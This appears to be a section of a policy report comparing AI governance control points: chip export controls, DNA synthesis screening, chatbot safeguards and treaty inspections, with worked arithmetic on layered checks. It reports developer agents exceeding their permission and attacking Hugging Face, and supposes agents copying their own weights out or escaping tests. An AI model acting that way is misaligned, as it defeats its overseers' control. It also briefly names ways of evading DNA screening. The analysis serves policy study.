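Governments could also use the same system for other purposes. Anthropic trains its classifiers on artificial examples written to fit a list of rules, which it calls a constitution. Replacing rules about weapons with rules about political dissent would require new examples but no new technology. China's standard for public chatbots already covers some political speech. Independent oversight and narrow legal limits on who may search the records would reduce this risk, but people would still have to trust the provider and the government to respect them.

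### Where a provider's control ends

None of these steps applies to someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computers. Ansari also describes networks that split one model across many strangers' computers, so that no single operator handles the whole request.

Safeguards on the leading closed models protect the most in the months before an open model can do the same dangerous thing, because until then people who want that ability have to go through a provider. After that, an attacker can download the open model instead, so a refusal is mainly an inconvenience.

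In terms of breadth, suppose safeguards stop 95% of dangerous requests across all the leading providers, but a third of the people they stop find an equally capable model elsewhere:

breadth after evasion = 95% × (1 − 1/3) ≈ 63%

Harmless users whom the classifiers refuse can switch models too, but a hospital or a company bound by a contract often can't switch as quickly as an individual. An attacker who gets a dangerous answer may still need materials or access that someone else controls, such as DNA from a supplier that checks its orders.

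## Which control points work against which dangers, and how do they combine?

An attacker who gets a dangerous answer out of a chatbot has beaten one check but may still face others. The checks that apply depend on the danger. A chatbot's classifiers don't affect a state that trains its own model, and customer checks don't cover a company's own AI agents.

### A rival state trains a leading model

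A government that wants to keep a hostile state from training a model as capable as the best ones will find that most control points lie inside that state's borders. The hostile state decides whether its developers must report training runs, filter their data or test models before release, and it can exempt its own projects.

Chips are the main exception, as long as the rival has to get the best ones, or the machines that make them, from abroad. Whether refusing to sell them can prevent a single large training run depends on how many get through anyway. Estimates of smuggling into China in 2024 start at 10,000 chips, with a middle figure of 140,000. If all of these were H100s running at 40% of their peak, repeating Grok 4's training run would take

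with 10,000 chips: 5 × 10^26 ÷ (10,000 × 4 × 10^14) ≈ 1.25 × 10^8 seconds ≈ 4 years

with 140,000 chips: 5 × 10^26 ÷ (140,000 × 4 × 10^14) ≈ 8.9 × 10^6 seconds ≈ 3.4 months

In reality many buyers hold the smuggled chips, and some of the chips are slower. But a state can order its companies to pool what they have, and it can add chips made at home. That leaves fewer for serving customers and running experiments, so chip controls may slow the rest of its AI industry more than they slow one priority project. Ball (2025) writes in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that even some leading supporters of the export controls accept this. They aim to deny China the economy-wide benefits of AI, which require far more computing than one model does. Ball adds that if a frontier model is itself a kind of weapon, the controls are unlikely to stop a rival from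 having one.

Other controls can stop the rival from taking a shortcut. Good security for model weights keeps it from stealing a finished model, and account checks make distillation harder. Satellite images may reveal a large site, but they don't give anyone the power to close it.

An agreement between the two states would make more control points usable. Under the plan Barnett describes, states would gather all large clusters into monitored data centres and forbid training runs above a set size. A state that expected such a ban might stockpile chips first, or refuse to open its military sites. If neither state trusted the monitoring equipment, both could switch the chips off and let each other's inspectors confirm it, but they would also lose the use of their existing models. Ansari expects signed records and proofs from secure hardware to matter more under a treaty than under one country's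 law, because several states could agree on who checks them.

States that cannot agree might threaten to sabotage each other's projects. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) rate the risk of war in that situation as high.

### A small group wants a biological weapon

A few people who want a model's help with a pathogen need very little computing. A dozen or so chips can run one copy of a large model, and renting that many is common. Limits on electricity, visas and travel do not affect them either.

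Early controls help only indirectly. A government can use a training-compute threshold to identify which developers are likely to reach a dangerous general ability first, but the threshold misses small biological models. Data filtering can remove rare facts from a model, but retraining easily restores them if the missing material is public. The decision to publish the weights matters much more. Until an equally capable open model exists, a group seeking to cause harm has to get past a provider's refusals, classifiers and account reviews. Once one exists, the group can use it instead, and only checks outside the model remain.

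One such check is the screening of DNA orders. Laboratories often order custom-made DNA from specialist companies by sending the sequence they want. Companies that screen orders compare this sequence with known *sequences of concern*, stretches of genetic material linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. If they find a match, staff check who the customer is and why they want the DNA, then fill, refuse or report the order. The check applies whichever AI model the customer used, and even if they used none.

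Nucleic acid screening began as a voluntary practice in the United States. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces it to the chemical synthesis of poliovirus in 2002, after which private groups developed screening software for suppliers. In 2024 the federal government made screening a condition of its life-science funding, as ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* sets out. In May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to revise or replace that framework.

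The replacement policy, NSTM-6, came out on 5 November 2026. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that also works on biological threats, describes its terms in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Anyone who receives federal life-science funding must buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from certified suppliers. These suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units of DNA, with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. They must also verify their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding at once and be ineligible for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution.

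The policy also covers benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA in the buyer's own laboratory. They must not run a job unless a verified screener has authorised it, with limited exceptions for offline use.

The policy takes full effect only in October 2027, and it does not apply to private companies, privately funded laboratories or individuals. A supplier that serves only these customers has little reason to pay for screening. NIST's duties depend on available funding, and a later president can change the policy without Congress.

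*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese newspaper report on coverage in the journal *Science*, describes further gaps that scientists have pointed out. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology warned that someone could order pieces too short for screening from several suppliers and join them. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University noted that the rule for benchtop machines covers only new ones, and that people can alter DNA without synthesising it from scratch. She also wants more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would reduce the harm from any epidemic, natural or deliberate.

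AI may make screening harder. In 2025 a team led by Microsoft researchers reported that screening software missed many toxins after an AI tool rewrote their sequences, and that an update to the software then caught most of them. NTI wants NIST to test screening software against AI-designed sequences.

Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, set out the targets of the biosecurity organisation Sentinel Bio for 2030. More than 80% of suppliers should screen both orders and customers, and 90% should recognise sequences of concern in realistic tests. If the 90% applied to the suppliers that screen, and an attacker chose a supplier at random, the chance of being caught would be

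80% × 90% = 72%

An attacker who knew which suppliers did not screen orders would use one of them. The organisation therefore also wants policies and public disclosures to leave attackers unsure which suppliers might let an order through.

Congress could extend screening to the whole American market. Bipartisan bills, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, are pending in both chambers but lapse in January 2027. NTI wants a combined bill early in the next Congress. The idea has unusually broad support. The chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed FAI's open letter *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), as did leaders of companies that make DNA. AI companies have an interest in checks that other industries carry out, but the DNA makers would bear some of the cost.

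American law does not bind suppliers that sell only abroad. In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Hopkins (2026) suggests that foreign suppliers may adopt screening to keep access to American customers. Hopkins also describes parallel efforts in Britain, the EU and New Zealand.

Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that another American policy, from July 2026, treats some categories of life-science research as too risky to pursue. The policy also holds researchers, institutions and funders accountable for reporting risks. It may prevent accidents and keep some dangerous knowledge from being created, but the loss of funding is no threat to a secret group that receives no grants.

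### A developer's own agents exceed their permission

Controls on who can buy or rent chips or use a model do not prevent harm by a developer's own agents, such as the harm OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face, because the developer may lawfully use both the chips and the model.

The controls that help are those inside the company, such as isolated tests, limits on agents' tools, and monitoring. Sastry and colleagues point out that internal use can be more dangerous than public use because a model inside the company may have access to private code and its own weights.

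A law that requires these controls can be quite precise because it applies to the few companies that run the most capable agents. A training-compute threshold helps to identify those companies, and a limit on their private research computing could give everyone more time. The main weakness is that the developer holds the logs, so officials depend on mandatory reports, inspectors or staff who speak up.

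If the agents run in a rented data centre, its owner can cut them off once somebody notices the problem. A developer that owns its data centres would have to cut them off itself. If an agent copied its weights to outside computers, the developer would face the same difficulty as with published weights. Good security at other organisations would still help, whoever the attacker was.

### The three dangers side by side

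| Control point | Rival state trains a leading model | Small group seeks a biological weapon | Developer's agents exceed permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip sales and rental | Delay it and make it costlier | Almost no effect | Almost no effect |
| Electricity and buildings | Help to find large sites | No effect | Slow growth at most |
| Training-compute threshold | Works only by agreement | Gives warning; misses small biological models | Shows whom to inspect |
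| Training data | Blocking distillation helps | Filtering removes some rare facts | Little effect |
| People | Weak and easy to evade | Little effect | Staff can report dangers |
| Tests, security and release | Security prevents theft of weights | Withholding weights is very important | Isolation helps; approval at release is too late |
| Usage safeguards | No effect on the rival's own model | Strong until an equal open model exists | Tool limits, monitoring and off switches help |
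| Outside the chain | Treaty inspections | DNA screening, vaccines | Better security at possible targets |

### Are controls on use enough?

In most industries the law restricts harmful products and makes manufacturers liable for damage. Sastry and colleagues expect AI law to do the same, but they give two reasons why this would not prevent the worst harms. First, regulators cannot find every copy of a model, since running one takes little computing power and people can share or steal the weights. Second, even a small deployment can cause great harm. A regulator that watched only the largest services, or only sensitive places such as power grids, could miss a single user who used a model to design a pathogen or a computer virus that then spread.

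The claim about copies is right for weights that somebody has published or stolen, but mostly wrong for a model that stays on its developer's servers, because the developer knows where it runs and can stop it. It therefore supports acting before weights are published or stolen, which a government can do through security rules and tests before release as well as through controls on chips. Sastry and colleagues prefer to track computing because they consider it the easiest input to monitor. Tracking computing works less well for specialised models. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took fewer than 10^23 operations to train, and they concede that controls on computing could be ineffective against a dangerous model trained with that little computing.

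The attack on Hugging Face, by agents that had no customers, supports their claim about disproportionate harm, although the damage was far from catastrophic. Their pathogen example is less convincing, because a design hurts nobody until someone makes it, and DNA suppliers may stop that person. A computer virus needs no laboratory, so there are fewer chances to stop it between the model's answer and the harm.

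Controls on use are therefore not enough when weights can escape or when the danger comes from the developer itself. But this does not mean that governments should control chips in every such case.

### The case for governing companies and uses

Ball would rely mainly on existing law to punish people who use AI for crimes such as fraud. Ball thinks rules written for particular uses of AI tend to become paperwork for every business that adopts AI. But Ball also thinks policing uses is not enough, because if AI agents committed 10,000 frauds in a day, the police would have to pursue each one, while the developer might have no duty to prevent the next.

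Ball proposes regulating the whole company that develops the models, including its internal models, research practices and security. Developers update their models almost weekly, so a rule for the company goes out of date less quickly than a rule for one model. Competing private bodies, authorised by the government, would certify developers that chose to join. Certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse but would remain liable for their own failures. Ball thinks few people would object to suing a company whose model escaped from a test and defrauded strangers.

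Ball accepts that export controls on chips have worked reasonably well, but thinks controls on computing are unsuitable for governing AI at home. A government has no reason to deny chips to its own economy, so it would have to monitor how they are used. A monitoring device in every chip would be a security flaw required by law, and at worst a way to spy on all AI computing. Ball cites the Chinese hackers who got into American telephone networks partly through wiretapping systems that the law required. Monitoring could also push users towards an underground market.

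Ball adds that controls on physical goods tend to expand as the goods leak, and cites the path from the first American chip rules to the Diffusion Rule. The government abandoned the Diffusion Rule, so this expansion is not inevitable, but the rule of November 2026 again applies worldwide.

The wiretapping example is strong evidence against mandatory monitoring inside chips, but it hardly applies to making developers report very large training runs or making cloud companies check their largest customers, since neither needs a new device. Ball also supports one rule for data centres, which would give builders faster permits in return for strict cybersecurity.

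Governing companies works well against runaway agents. It helps against a small group only while the group depends on a company's servers, and it does nothing about a rival state. Voluntary certification may also miss the worst developers. A large American company has good reason to want protection from lawsuits, but a foreign developer that publishes its weights may have little to fear from American courts.

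### Three checks and a way round two of them

Several imperfect checks can be very effective together. In an invented example, DNA screening misses 30% of attackers, a chatbot's classifier misses 20% and account review misses 10%. An attacker has to get past all three. If the checks fail independently, the share who succeed is

30% × 20% × 10% = 0.6%

Now suppose half the attackers use an open-weight model. They avoid the classifier and the account review and face only DNA screening:

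(50% × 30%) + (50% × 0.6%) = 15.3%

About 25 times as many attackers get through, even though none of the checks has become worse. A perfect classifier would reduce the share who get through only to 15%, because attackers using the open model bypass it. Halving the misses in DNA screening would reduce it to about 7.7%. Once a good open model exists, a government therefore gains more from improving the check that every attacker still faces than from improving the classifier.

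Checks are rarely independent. An attacker skilled enough to disguise a request may also be good at disguising an order. In the worst case, the 10% who get past account review would also get past the other two checks. Then 10% of attackers, instead of 0.6%, succeed even when nobody has an open model.

Extra checks also burden more harmless users. If each of the three checks independently stops 1% of harmless users, together they stop about 3%. A system can therefore stop most attackers and still be too burdensome for a hospital laboratory that has to pass every check.

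### How one control changes another

Restricting one input gives developers more reason to seek alternatives. American limits on chips pushed DeepSeek to use them more efficiently and other Chinese companies to rent them abroad. DeepSeek then published many of its methods, so others with few chips can use them too. A control aimed at a rival state may therefore make capable models cheaper for everyone, including small groups. The effect may be modest, since Sastry and colleagues note that developers already have strong reasons to be efficient.

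Controls can also make each other more effective. Inspectors can use chip sales records to decide which buildings to visit, and electricity readings to help check the number of chips the owner declares. Testers can use reports of large training runs to decide which new models to examine.

Combining records can make an alarm much more precise. Suppose a chatbot's classifier flags 95 dangerous users and 1,000 harmless ones, and all of them order DNA (the numbers are again invented). The DNA supplier's screening flags 90% of the dangerous orders and 1% of the harmless ones. If investigators look only at people flagged by both, they find about 86 dangerous users and ten harmless ones. The share of alarms that are real rises from 9% to about 90%, but investigators miss nine or ten dangerous users whom the classifier flagged.

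Virologists would weaken this result because their legitimate work sets off both alarms. If 200 of the harmless users were virologists and screening flagged half of their orders, only about 44% of the double alarms would be real. Linking the records also requires chatbot companies and DNA suppliers to share information about their customers, most of whom have done nothing wrong.

Sometimes one control can replace another. Ansari compares 20 controls on running models with controls on hardware and finds nine that do much the same job in both places. A cloud company can check who rents its chips, for example, and a model provider can check who uses its model. Ansari argues that the two versions give comparable coverage under two conditions:

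- The activity that the regulator cares about happens mainly at the stage it controls.
- Developers can replace training with computing during use, or the reverse, only to a limited extent.

An activity cannot happen mainly at both stages, so in practice the first condition mostly determines where a regulator should act. A regulator would use controls on hardware against a rival's attempt to train a leading model, and controls on use against a request for help with a weapon.

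The second condition is becoming less certain to hold as models gain more from working longer on each question. A regulator that watches only training would miss those gains, while one that watches only use would miss a developer that adds the same ability through further training. Ansari then gives more importance to three controls that cover both stages, all of which rely on evidence from the chips: monitoring models that run across several sites, certificates that link an answer to the hardware that produced it, and limits on where a model may run.

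Seven of the 20 have no hardware version at all, including filters on answers and limits on what an agent may do. Even a perfect system of chip controls could not replace them. (The one remaining control, a mathematical proof of what a model computed, needs different methods for training and use.)

### Power over computing

A government can misuse any of these controls. It can withhold chips to win a trade dispute, search chatbot records to find its critics, or keep an inconvenient scientist from travelling. Officials who screen DNA orders could learn what a company is researching before it has applied for a patent. Ball expects a central AI regulator to attract lobbying from doctors, lawyers, teachers and other groups whose work AI threatens. These groups might ask for a rule requiring a licensed professional to review a model's answers.

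Control over computing is the most serious of these powers because so many activities depend on it. A government that could switch off any large cluster could stop a dangerous training run, but it could also shut down a newspaper's website or an opposition party's campaign. Sastry and colleagues warn that a ruling group can use such power to entrench itself and suppress dissent. Hackers might also take over a remote off switch, and a central register of chips would be valuable to spies.

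Centralisation can reduce one danger while increasing another. Barnett and Scher use their judgement to rate the risks of four possible futures. They rate a single American national project that tries to control AI worldwide as low risk for misuse by malicious groups, since few people could get the model, but high risk for locking in a harmful regime. They rate private development with little regulation as high risk for misuse and medium for lock-in. They rate an international halt, which they favour, as low risk for misuse but still medium for lock-in.

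Leaving computing unregulated would not prevent concentration either. A few companies already supply most of the chips and cloud services, and one of them could use its position for political ends, though Sastry and colleagues see no sign that this has happened so far. A regulator could restrain such a company or ally with it.

Narrow rules leave less room for abuse. Sastry and colleagues would exempt consumer chips and small clusters, control computing only where waiting for harm is unacceptable, and regularly review which chips the rules cover. In early 2024 they estimated that renting enough computing for 10^26 operations would cost at least $100 million, far beyond the means of any individual, university laboratory or start-up. As computing gets cheaper, a threshold set at that level will cover smaller organisations unless it is raised.

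The type of power matters as well as the number of people affected. An official who receives reports of large training runs can do much less damage than one who can stop them. Sastry and colleagues discuss requiring several parties to approve the riskiest runs, so that no official or company could decide alone. A similar rule for off switches would make them harder to abuse, but also slower to use against agents that can break into another company's systems within hours.
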